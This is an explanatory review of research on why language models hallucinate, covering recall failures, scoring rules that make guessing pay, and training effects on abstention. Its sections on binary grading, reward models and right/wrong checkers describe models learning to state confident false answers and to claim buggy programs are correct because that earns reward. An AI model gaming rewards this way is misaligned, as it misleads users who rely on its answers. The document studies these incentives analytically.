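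That conclusion covers only a narrow range of rare facts, since even the least-viewed page in the sample is a Wikipedia article. Developers are likely to train on Wikipedia, and Calderon and colleagues chose it partly because they wanted facts that models had probably encoded. A high encoding rate for Wikipedia facts gives no reason to think a model has stored a fact like Adam Kalai's birthday. The singleton bound concerns facts of that kind, so the two results don't conflict.

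Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the direction of the article and 74% when asked in reverse, and 12 of the 13 models did worse in reverse. When given four options to choose from, nine models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that models have the association in both directions but fail to produce the reversed answer.

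However, a simpler explanation for the multiple-choice result is that the model uses only the forward association, from band to bassist. The options for the reversed question about Bobby Paterson are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue, so a model can recall the bassist of each band and pick the one that had Paterson. A correct choice therefore shows that the fact is stored, but not that the model can recall the band from Paterson's name.

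### How large the gap really is

The two pass rules enlarge the difference between encoding and recall. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage, would pass at least one of two encoding questions 98% of the time and all four recall questions 52% of the time. The measured gap would be 46 points, even though the passage made no difference. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so the true effect is smaller, but the published figures allow a partial correction. GPT-5 fails on 17% of the facts it has encoded when only the two direct questions count, and on 35% when all four count. About half of its measured recall gap therefore comes from also requiring the reversed answer.

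The passage may also help the model guess, since a hundred words about a band narrow down who its bassist could be, and a correct guess could be mistaken for encoding. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by selecting answers that a reader couldn't guess from the text. They also repeated the analysis with stricter thresholds, including one that required over 99% of gradable responses to be correct, and the strongest models still appeared to have encoded nearly all the facts. The recall gap therefore seems real, though its size depends heavily on what one means by knowing a fact.

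The test provides little evidence about why a model answers when recall fails. Models were instructed to reply with only an answer, and the graders set aside abstentions and answers too vague to judge. A question with one wrong answer and seven abstentions therefore scores zero, the same as a question with eight wrong answers. If a model abstained on every question in a group, the fact was excluded from the results. Less than 5% of responses were set aside, which suggests that models nearly always answered under these instructions, even on facts they couldn't recall. In terms of the earlier worked example, WikiProfile measures recall while the prompt keeps the rate of guessing near its maximum.

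### Thinking as an aid to recall

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but couldn't recall directly. This is surprising because a question like who played bass in Love and Money needs no chain of reasoning. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

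Calderon and colleagues consider three ways thinking could help. It might make a model's answers more varied, so that the right one comes up more often by chance. The model might infer the answer from other facts, for instance that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club for new bands. Or the extra text might include details that help the model retrieve the stored fact, much as people recall a name on the tip of their tongue by thinking of related things.

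Luck doesn't fit the results for models trained to think, because they became more consistent, with more of their eight answers correct. The smaller Gemma models, which think only when a prompt tells them to, became less consistent, so luck may explain much of their results. Inference is harder to rule out. Thinking recovered fewer than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded, which suggests that a fact usually has to be stored for thinking to recover it. But as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that has stored little about a band also has little to reason from.

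For reversed questions, a model might list likely bands while thinking and check each one in the forward direction. That would replace one hard retrieval with several easy ones and explain why thinking nearly closes the reversal gap. Calderon and colleagues did not test whether models do this.

However thinking helps, it reduces a model's false answers to such questions without changing what the model has stored or the reward for abstaining. This is evidence that some false answers come from failed recall, but it doesn't show that the model had to answer in those cases rather than abstain.

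### Right answers at low probability

When a model fails to recall a fact, the right answer may still have some probability. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise that probability. They had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each produce several answers to a question without reasoning first. Another model scored each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and training made answers that scored above their group's average more likely. The team removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so the models could not learn the tested facts during training.

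On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama, from 23% to 37% for OLMo and from 21% to 34% for Qwen. A 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen improved by about the same amount, from 35% to 50%. The improvement is unlikely to come from learning the expected answer format, because ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers would teach the format just as well, and it slightly lowered Llama's accuracy.

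To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before training and counted how many were right. Among questions on which the model's most likely answer had been wrong, training corrected about 52% of those where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% of those where it had appeared at least 65 times. Even in the 9-to-16 group, the models must have had real information about many of the questions. A right answer in about a tenth of samples could be a lucky guess, but training on unrelated facts would not make a guesser right half the time.

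Training even corrected the answers to 6–13% of the questions for which the right answer had never appeared in 128 samples. Those right answers could still have had a nonzero probability, since an answer with a 1% probability has a 28% chance of never appearing in that many samples. In a similar comparison with more samples, Yang and colleagues found that models gave the right answer about as often in one or two attempts after training as in 16 or 32 attempts before it. With 256 attempts, the original models did nearly as well as the trained ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mostly moved probability towards answers the models could already produce.

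The method failed on SimpleQA, where all three models stayed at about 4–5% accuracy. Yang and colleagues blame a shortage of right answers to reward. Models of this size may also not have stored most of the facts in SimpleQA, in which case the method couldn't help them recall those facts. This fits the Gemma results on WikiProfile, where small models failed mainly because they hadn't stored the facts.

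The accuracy measure and the reward both score a wrong answer the same as an abstention. Some of the improvement could therefore come from questions that a model declined before training and answered afterwards. The results show that a model can recall more without learning new facts, but they don't show what share of false answers training removed.

### Errors that disappear when the wording changes

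Kim and colleagues name two main groups of wrong answers in their experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. "Semantic illusions" are the 62% that some variation could correct. The name comes from a trick question, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", to which people reply "two" although they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulations" are the 36% that stayed wrong without any expression of doubt.

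For most semantic illusions, rewording the question rarely produced the right answer. Over 30 rewordings, Gemma answered the median one correctly only 17% of the time, and Llama only 13%. These questions resemble those in Yang and colleagues' study, where the right answer was available but unlikely.

Some of the correct answers may just be lucky guesses. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly has a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts, and the 62% figure is based on ten rewordings. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings contained no hints, but this doesn't rule out luck. However, more rewordings could only reclassify confabulations as semantic illusions, so 36% is an upper limit on the facts that were out of reach.

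The distinction does predict which remedies work. Seven error-correction methods based on a model's uncertainty fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information, such as retrieved documents, fixed about 20% of confabulations. One would expect this if the models lacked or couldn't recall the relevant facts in many of these cases.

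Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests, but this may not contradict these results, because they compared average success under two wordings of each question. An average can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

The classification makes the reward explanation harder to test, because a question counts as a semantic illusion if the model gets it right even once, however often it says "I don't know" the rest of the time. When Kim and colleagues invited the models to admit uncertainty, the share of semantic illusions rose only from 62% to 64%. This doesn't show that the models kept giving false answers to those questions, because a question could keep the label even if the models abstained more often.

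### What takes the place of the missing fact

If false answers came from corrupted stored facts, a model would tend to repeat the same wrong answer, and the right one would no longer be stored. If the model were guessing blindly, its wrong answers would be spread across all answers of the right type. A third possibility is substitution, where the model gives a related or better-known answer even though the right one is still available.

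Voting experiments by Yang and colleagues are evidence against the idea that wrong answers are generally scattered guesses. Before reinforcement learning, they had each model answer a question 32 times and took the most frequent answer, which improved accuracy only slightly. If the wrong answers had been spread thinly over many possibilities, a right answer that appeared in a tenth of the samples would often have been the most frequent. So for many questions, one wrong answer must have come up more often than the right one. The right answer had not been erased, since training could still bring it out.

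That leaves open whether the competing answer is a related item. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks which scientist it is. In the paper's example, the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the added fact is that the person did not formulate special relativity. A model that responds to the link between relativity and Einstein will wrongly answer Einstein.

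The models, versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors and the worst made 3.4%, so the models had trouble retrieving the facts, not comparing them. Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of the errors came on comparisons where the model had answered both separate questions correctly, and at most 5.5% came where it had answered both incorrectly. More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT a little and Gemini not at all.

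Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that occur often in training text. They prove that the more frequent association prevails if the prompt does not shift the odds between the two candidates. But a decisive fact ought to shift those odds, so in assuming that the prompt doesn't, they assume much of what needs explaining. They also had no access to the training text, so they couldn't check how frequent any association was.

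Hu and colleagues checked whether models simply prefer famous people, measuring fame by page views, article length and links on Wikipedia. Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. In its low-thinking setting, Claude made errors on 17% of these questions and on 34% of the rest, and every other model setting showed the same pattern. Better-known names do not seem to displace lesser-known ones in general. The researchers suggest that specific links, such as those between a person and an award or an institution, lead models to the wrong name, but they did not test those links directly.

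The wrong answers don't show whether the model made a substitution by following a strong association or picked at random, because each question has only two options and the wrong one is always a related scientist. Low-thinking Claude erred on 19% of the questions for which it had both facts, but a model that guessed at random on 38% of those questions and got the rest right would err about as often. To demonstrate substitution, researchers would have to let the model answer freely and compare each wrong answer with the items closest to the right one.

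Calderon and colleagues print a few free-form answers among their examples of disputes between graders. Asked for the name of the wall around a church in Ollur, India, one Gemma model replied "Perimeter Wall", when the answer was "Elephant Wall". GPT-5-mini named the Black Panther Party when the answer was Fred Hampton, one of its leaders. Both answers look like the nearest available description or association, but these examples were chosen because they were hard to grade, so they are not a fair sample.

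The evidence makes substitution more plausible than random corruption, but it doesn't establish how common substitution is. The difference matters for abstention because substitution can produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, the disagreement was a sign that the answers were unreliable. But if a model gives the same wrong answer in 80 of 100 samples and the right one in 10, its answers agree about as well as they would for a fact it knows. These errors are closer to sincere mistakes than to bluffs, and a reward for abstaining could reduce them only if the model had some other sign that the answer was wrong.

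## Why scoring and reward can make guessing the best policy

A model that can't recall a fact can still answer "I don't know." Under the most common kind of grading, that answer never scores better than a guess, though it can under other kinds.

### Binary grading

Binary grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Suppose a question has M plausible answers, at least one of them correct. The probabilities the test-taker gives to each answer being correct add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability of 1/M or more. Giving that answer earns at least 1/M points on average, while abstaining earns 0. If the question asks for someone's birthday, M is 365 and the best guess earns at least 1/365 of a point on average.

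The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or how much it knows. As Kalai and colleagues note in the preprint, it also covers models with a search engine, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search doesn't settle the question. The proof does require the question to have a correct answer other than an abstention. Some questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, don't meet this condition. One says that a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that one can't tell, so a model that guesses loses the point.

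The result shows only which response is best. A model would still need some process of training or selection to adopt that response.

### Penalties for errors

If a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention still scores 0, an answer with a chance q of being right scores q − (1 − q)L on average. Answering is therefore better than abstaining only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). The table gives this threshold for four penalties and the average score for three answers.

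| Penalty L | Answer only if q exceeds | Birthday guess, q = 1/365 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.995 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.989 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.973 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. This must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%, and the *Nature* version gives the penalty as 3.

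C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970 in work on automatic recognition. Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have also penalized wrong answers. An examiner can get the same effect by giving partial credit for a blank. If a blank earns 0.75 points and an error earns nothing, a test-taker should again answer only when more than 75% sure.

A small penalty is enough to stop blind guessing when there are many possible answers. For a birthday, any penalty L above 1/364 makes a blind guess lose points on average. On a multiple-choice question with four options, L has to exceed 1/3. To discourage a guess with a 60% chance of being right, it has to exceed 1.5. In theory, then, it is much easier to remove the incentive to invent a stranger's birthday than the incentive to offer a decent hunch.

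Choosing L is a matter of judgment. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which would require a model to be 99% sure before answering. In the notes for Kalai's MIT lecture, he and his colleagues argue that one penalty can't suit every question, because a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity does more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank giving no answer below a correct answer but above a wrong one. This ranking implies that L should be positive, but it doesn't determine how large L should be.

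### How training would act on the reward

Suppose a model can't recall the answer to a question. It guesses with probability p and otherwise abstains. A parameter θ sets p through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning moves θ in the direction that raises the average reward, by an amount proportional to the gradient, which is the slope of the average reward with respect to θ.

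Under binary grading the average reward is pq. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so the gradient is

p(1 − p)q

This is positive for any q above zero. However unlikely the guess is to be right, training makes the model guess more often. With an error penalty, the gradient becomes

p(1 − p)(q − (1 − q)L)

When q is below the threshold, this is negative, so training makes the model abstain more often. The table applies both formulas to a birthday guess. The last column gives the chance that eight independent responses include at least one guess and one abstention.

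| Guessing probability p | Gradient, binary grading | Gradient, L = 1 | Eight responses include both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00068 | −0.249 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.00025 | −0.090 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 0.000027 | −0.0098 | 7.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.0000027 | −0.00099 | 0.8% |

Binary grading encourages guessing a birthday about 360 times less strongly than grading with L = 1 discourages it. If a model trained only on strangers' birthdays, binary reward would be very slow to teach it to guess.

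But a network doesn't have a separate parameter for each question. Suppose one parameter controls guessing on everything the model can't recall, and 10% of those guesses are right. The gradient at p = 0.5 is then 0.025, about 36 times the gradient for birthdays alone. The model would learn to guess birthdays mainly because guesses on other questions earn reward.

If a single parameter shared across all questions decides whether a model answers, a penalty for wrong answers can also make it abstain on questions whose answers it recalls. In the earlier example of 100 questions, a model recalled 60 answers and had a 10% chance of guessing each of the others, so it would get 64% right if it answered everything. With L = 1, answering everything still scores better than abstaining, so the model keeps guessing. With L = 3, the threshold of 75% is above 64%, and training pushes the model to abstain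 on everything, including the 60 questions whose answers it recalls. To abstain only on the other 40, it needs an internal signal that separates them from the 60, and a penalty can reward the use of such a signal but can't supply it.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), a model that almost never abstains gets almost no gradient towards abstaining, even if wrong guesses are heavily penalized. With L = 1 and steps proportional to the gradient, a model that starts out guessing 99.9% of the time takes about 76 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 90%. In practice, the trainer has to sample an abstention before it can reward one.

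In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derive the same factor for GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples a group of responses to one question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. For a choice between two kinds of response, the expected update from a group of n is (n − 1) × p(1 − p) × the difference in their average rewards. If every response in the group is a guess, the group provides no information about whether abstaining would have been better.

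Under binary reward, GRPO pushes a model towards guessing only through groups that contain a right answer. *TruthRL* (2025) explains that a wrong answer and an abstention in the same group get the same score, so the update doesn't favour either. A group with no right answers therefore has no effect. In a group of eight blind guesses at a birthday, the chance that at least one is right is only about 2%.

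The gradient also vanishes at the other extreme, when a model abstains on every question. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that a fixed penalty can drive a model to this point, leaving no right answers to reinforce. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a related difficulty with rewarding a model for abstaining and then explaining what is missing from the question. The model succeeds so rarely at first that it needs supervised examples before reinforcement learning can help.

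This makes the reward explanation harder to test. If a model keeps guessing after its developers introduce a penalty, it may have no internal signal of when it doesn't know the answer, or it may have abstained too rarely to learn from the penalty.

### From incentive to model

A rule for scoring tests can change models only if it affects training or the choice of which model to train or release. It could do this in three ways.

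One way binary grading enters training is through reinforcement learning with a right/wrong checker. A program compares the model's answer with a reference or runs tests on its code, and the result is the reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes the standard reward for short factual questions as one point for a correct answer and zero for an answer that is wrong or expresses uncertainty, so the gradient above applies. When Gao and colleagues used such a reward on factual questions, abstention soon fell to zero.

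A checker can even reward a false statement. Bottman and Oblomkov consider a model that has to say whether a program is correct. If it says the program has a bug, it must supply an input on which the program fails, which a computer can confirm. But tests can't confirm that a program has no bugs. If the checker rewards the answer "correct" whenever the tests find nothing, it rewards that answer for every faulty program whose bug the tests miss. For those programs, the false answer is sure to be rewarded, while the honest one is rewarded only if the model finds an input that makes the program fail.

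Training on human preferences can also reward confident guessing. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer confident answers, the reward model can learn to give them higher scores.

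Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five reward models favour confident answers. They used questions with known answers and began each response with either "The answer is" or an expression of doubt. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had found a similar bias with numerical confidence scores. Given two copies of the same response, reward models scored the one with the higher stated confidence higher, whether or not the response was good.

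These experiments compare confident answers with hedged ones, and reward models might score an outright "I don't know" differently. They also test only the reward models, not the chatbots trained with them. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give a formula for how training could turn a difference in reward into a difference in behavior. If training makes the probability of a response proportional to e^(βR), where R is its reward and β sets how strongly training follows the reward, a response that scores one unit higher than another is e^β times as likely. With β = 2, that is about seven times. But they don't measure how large the effect is in a real chatbot.

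Preference training can reward a guess that has no chance of being right, because confident wording earns the reward by itself when the rater can't check the facts. Similarly, if raters like answers that cite references but don't look them up, an invented reference could earn as much reward as a real one. That might help explain the false references that the singleton bound doesn't, although none of these studies tested it. However, the preprint by Kalai and colleagues cites evidence that preference training reduces hallucinations, including the repetition of common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

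The remaining route is through developers, who compare many versions of a model and keep the ones that do well on prominent tests. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that admits uncertainty whenever it should, and a similar Model B that always guesses. Model B scores higher under binary grading, so developers who choose by that score will choose Model B, even if no one trained either model on the test. This route also avoids the vanishing gradient, since developers can compare two finished models however rarely each abstains. But it works only if some candidates abstain more than others.

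### What the main benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards to find out how common binary grading is. Nine of the ten give no credit for abstaining.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | Multiple choice | None |
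| IFEval | Following instructions | Program checks the text | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with correct answer | None |
| WildBench | Real user requests | Language model gives 1–10 | Partial |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, hardest level | Competition mathematics | Match with correct answer | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice | None |
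| SWE-bench | Repairing software | Program runs tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | Multiple choice or match with correct answer | None |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and a 5 or 6 to a fair response with some problems, such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly false answer.

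Several of these tests use a language model as the grader, and such graders sometimes accept wrong answers, which raises the expected score for guessing. If a grader accepted 5% of false birthdays, a blind guess would score about 0.053 points on average, 19 times as much as under perfect grading, while abstaining would still score zero.

Humanity's Last Exam asks models to rate their confidence and reports how well those ratings match their accuracy, but its main score is still the share of right answers. Kalai and colleagues also warn against treating the confidence measure as a measure of hallucination, because a model that gave only wrong answers and rated its confidence in each at 0% would score perfectly on it.

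The survey covers prominent tests as of June 2025, not a random sample of all benchmarks. It is good evidence that the incentive exists, but not of how strongly developers respond to it, since they also run private tests and listen to their users.

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring influences models through developers' choices, because developers in effect optimize scores throughout development, including when they select data, architectures and algorithms. In the summary for OpenAI, they say that leaderboards based on accuracy motivate developers to build models that guess. They don't measure the effect of this on training in either text. In the *Nature* paper's experiment, they give different instructions to finished models without training any, so the experiment can't show how much guessing leaderboards have caused.

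OpenAI's own release of gpt-5-thinking-mini is a counterexample, since that model abstained on about half of SimpleQA and scored slightly below o4-mini on accuracy. As in the earlier worked example, guessing less may lower a score by only a few points, and a developer could easily accept that in return for fewer complaints. The pressure to favor guessing would be strongest between versions that are otherwise nearly equal.

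### What an incentive would look like in the answers

Binary grading encourages models to give specific answers as well as to answer often. If only one exact date counts as correct, "sometime in autumn" earns nothing even if it is true, while "September 30" has some chance of a point. Adding "but I'm not sure" to a date earns no more points, and it would lower the score under a reward model with the bias that Fein and colleagues found. Training on these rewards therefore favours giving one exact date without a hedge.

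Random damage, by contrast, could make a stored date vague or unreadable as easily as it could change it into another exact date. It also wouldn't lead the model to hedge less. Reward therefore explains a pattern of nearly all exact, confident errors better than random damage does.

This comparison can't settle the question, because a base model that nobody has graded also produces exact dates. The reward explains why the model still does so after later training, which could have taught it to say "I don't know".

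A better test is to change the penalty for an error, L. If a model is following an incentive, it should give an answer that has a 60% chance of being right when L is 1 and withhold it when L is 3. A model with a corrupted record, and no sign that the record is wrong, would repeat it under either penalty. The model should also withhold incorrect answers more often than correct ones. If a higher penalty made it withhold both equally often, it would have become more cautious without using any information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

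Researchers can change the penalty for a wrong answer by stating it in the question or by retraining the model under a different reward. A model trained only under binary grading may ignore a stated penalty because no such statement ever affected its reward, so this would not count against the reward explanation. If the model also kept guessing after retraining, that would be much harder to reconcile with the reward explanation, provided the model had sampled enough abstentions to learn from.

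If a model guesses less when a question states a penalty for wrong answers, this shows that it had a usable signal of its uncertainty and that the answers it withheld were not sincere errors. It doesn't show that an earlier reward taught the model to guess, since the habit could have come from next-word training.

### Whether guessing on mathematics carries over to facts

The main objection to the reward explanation is that most of these rewards have little to do with obscure facts. Right/wrong checkers are easiest to build for mathematics and code. Of the ten benchmarks in the survey, only GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam depend heavily on knowledge, and the first two are multiple-choice. A model might learn to always attempt an equation and still decline to give a stranger's birthday. The two tasks look different, and an attempt at an equation often succeeds because the model can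 work out the answer. The o1 models' early SimpleQA results also showed that training on reasoning doesn't always increase guessing.

Some evidence suggests that the habit carries over. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares models on factual questions and finds that those with stronger right/wrong reinforcement learning attempt far more of them, which it calls "attempt inflation". But if the models also differ in other ways, the comparison can't show that the reward was responsible. It also treats fewer unattempted questions as better, a small example of the norm that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

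Abstention learned on one kind of question also seems to carry over to others. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, report that ordinary reinforcement learning can cut refusals by more than 80%. When they made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable mathematics, refusals recovered, and the improvement extended to factual questions. Models therefore probably use some of the same mechanisms to decide whether to answer both kinds of question. A habit of guessing could plausibly spread in the same way, although this result shows only the spread of abstention.

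The objection is also weaker when the reward applies directly to facts. Gao and colleagues used a right/wrong reward on factual questions, so their models didn't need to carry a habit over from mathematics. But this was a research project with fairly small models, and it doesn't show how much of a commercial chatbot's training uses such questions.

If developers look at factual tests, their choices could affect factual answers without any transfer. SimpleQA records abstentions separately from errors, but Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy is often used as its main result, contrary to its creators' intentions. A developer who compares two models by accuracy rewards guesses about facts.

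## Training experiments that raise or lower guessing

Researchers can test the reward explanation directly by training copies of one model on the same questions under different rewards, then counting false answers and abstentions. In the earlier formula, training can change k, the share of questions the model recalls, or g, the share of the rest on which it guesses. The reward explanation is about g, so these experiments are most useful when they also measure k. Developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers before using any reward, and that can change both k and g.

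### Fine-tuning on answers the model doesn't know

In 2023 John Schulman argued that fine-tuning on example answers can teach a model to make things up. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, describe the idea as the model copying the behavior of answering, regardless of what it knows. Suppose the person who wrote an example answer looked up a birthday that the model never stored. The model can't learn from this example to recall the date, but it can learn to answer such questions with a date. Nobody scores the model's answers at this stage, so it can learn to guess this way without being rewarded for it.

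In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with trivia questions from TriviaQA. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 12 answers to each question and called the question unfamiliar if many of the answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned one copy on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as new questions became less familiar. They fine-tuned another copy to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions and to answer the others correctly. As new questions became less familiar, this copy said "I don't know" more often instead.

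Another copy was trained on "I don't know" answers just as often, but regardless of whether the question was unfamiliar, and its answers didn't vary with familiarity. Admissions of ignorance in the training data therefore teach a model when to abstain only if they match the gaps in that particular model's knowledge, which the people writing the examples usually can't see.

Kang and colleagues also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. They arranged the training data so that the correct answer to unfamiliar questions was B half the time and C the other half, while the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across all four letters. On new questions the model didn't know, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. It had learned this default from the unfamiliar training examples, which it couldn't learn in any other way.

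*TruthRL* gives figures for a similar comparison. Researchers at Meta and two universities trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and tested it on CRAG and three other question sets without giving it any documents. Before training, the model answered 32.1% of questions correctly and 53.1% incorrectly, and abstained on the remaining 14.8%. Fine-tuning on correct answers eliminated abstention and raised false answers to 75.2%. The team also tried R-Tuning, which changes the training answer to "I don't know" if none of 256 sampled answers is right. With R-Tuning, the model gave false answers to 33.5% of questions and abstained on 46.6%.

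The change in abstention fits Schulman's argument, but the model fine-tuned on correct answers also got fewer questions right (24.8%). Guessing instead of abstaining can't explain that drop, since extra guesses can only add right answers. The model may have stopped reasoning before it answered. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 83.0% to 16.3%, while a version trained on the model's own written reasoning scored 79.5%. Fine-tuning on answers doesn't always lower accuracy this much. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model this way, accuracy fell by about 1 point on TriviaQA and rose by 6 points on PopQA, a set that includes many obscure subjects.

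### Damage to facts the model already knew

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked whether fine-tuning a model on new facts interferes with its use of facts it already knows. According to the summary in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), models hallucinated more as the share of new knowledge in the fine-tuning data increased.

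Kaplan and colleagues rebuilt this experiment, mainly with the small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They asked the model each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt, and kept only the questions it always got right (known facts) or never got right (unknown facts). They fine-tuned it on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other known facts. The model learned the question format in the first one or two passes through the data, and accuracy on the test facts reached 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell to 78%. A copy trained only on known facts finished at 96%.

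Schulman's argument might explain the drop if a habit of answering without knowledge spreads to questions the model could answer. Or new facts may overwrite or disturb similar old ones. To separate the two explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented places and the countries they belong to. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million blended names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million codes lowered it by no more than 4.

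The damage also increased with resemblance to real cities. With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 for names with two parts replaced by code, 7.2 for names with one part replaced, and 10.3 for realistic names. Before any fine-tuning, the four groups already ranked in this order by how similar their internal representations in the model were to those of real cities.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory in which each subject has a key, a list of numbers that the network uses to look up the answer. If the network learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also changes for every other place, by an amount proportional to the overlap between that place's key and Bergadena's. Milan's key overlaps a lot, so Milan gets a push towards Greece. Over M new facts, the pushes partly cancel, and their typical size grows with

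√(M × average squared overlap)

If the overlap stays fixed, going from 10,000 to a million facts makes the typical push ten times as large. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once the pushes exceed the lead that "Italy" had over the next-best country. This account predicts which facts are most at risk, but not how many the model will lose. It could also explain substitution, because the wrong answer would be a real country that the new facts had strengthened. Dang and colleagues mention a similar finding from other researchers, that after a model learns new facts, the words in those facts' answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

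The harm to old facts also depends on which layers are updated. When Kaplan and colleagues used the same training examples but updated only the attention layers, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. Updating only the feed-forward layers lowered accuracy on old facts as much as updating every layer. Exposure to unknown answers therefore did little harm to old facts when the model didn't store the new ones.

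Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference, not copied behavior, is a main cause of these errors. That is convincing for the questions they tested, all of which the model could answer before fine-tuning. Schulman's argument is mainly about questions the model can't answer, for which the relevant measure is how often it guesses when it could abstain. Kaplan and colleagues didn't measure abstention. They show that fine-tuning can lower recall, and Kang and colleagues show that it can change what a model does when it can't recall an answer. Both effects can occur in the same training run.

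In ordinary instruction tuning, the loss of recall seems modest. After Kaplan and colleagues trained the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies, its accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, 7.4 points below the best accuracy in any of their runs. They prevented most of the loss by penalizing the model for moving away from the answer probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. Accuracy then ended at 85.2%, and the quality of the model's replies didn't decline.

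### Preference training

Preference training adds a reward, but the evidence on how it affects guessing is less direct. The best-known result, published in 2023, is still that GPT-4 became less calibrated after reinforcement learning. That comparison had no control group, so it can't show which part of the training was responsible. It also measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, and a model that becomes less calibrated on those doesn't necessarily abstain less. Models may also keep some information about their uncertainty after preference training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, cite a finding that models trained on human preferences are better calibrated in the confidence they state than in their answer probabilities.

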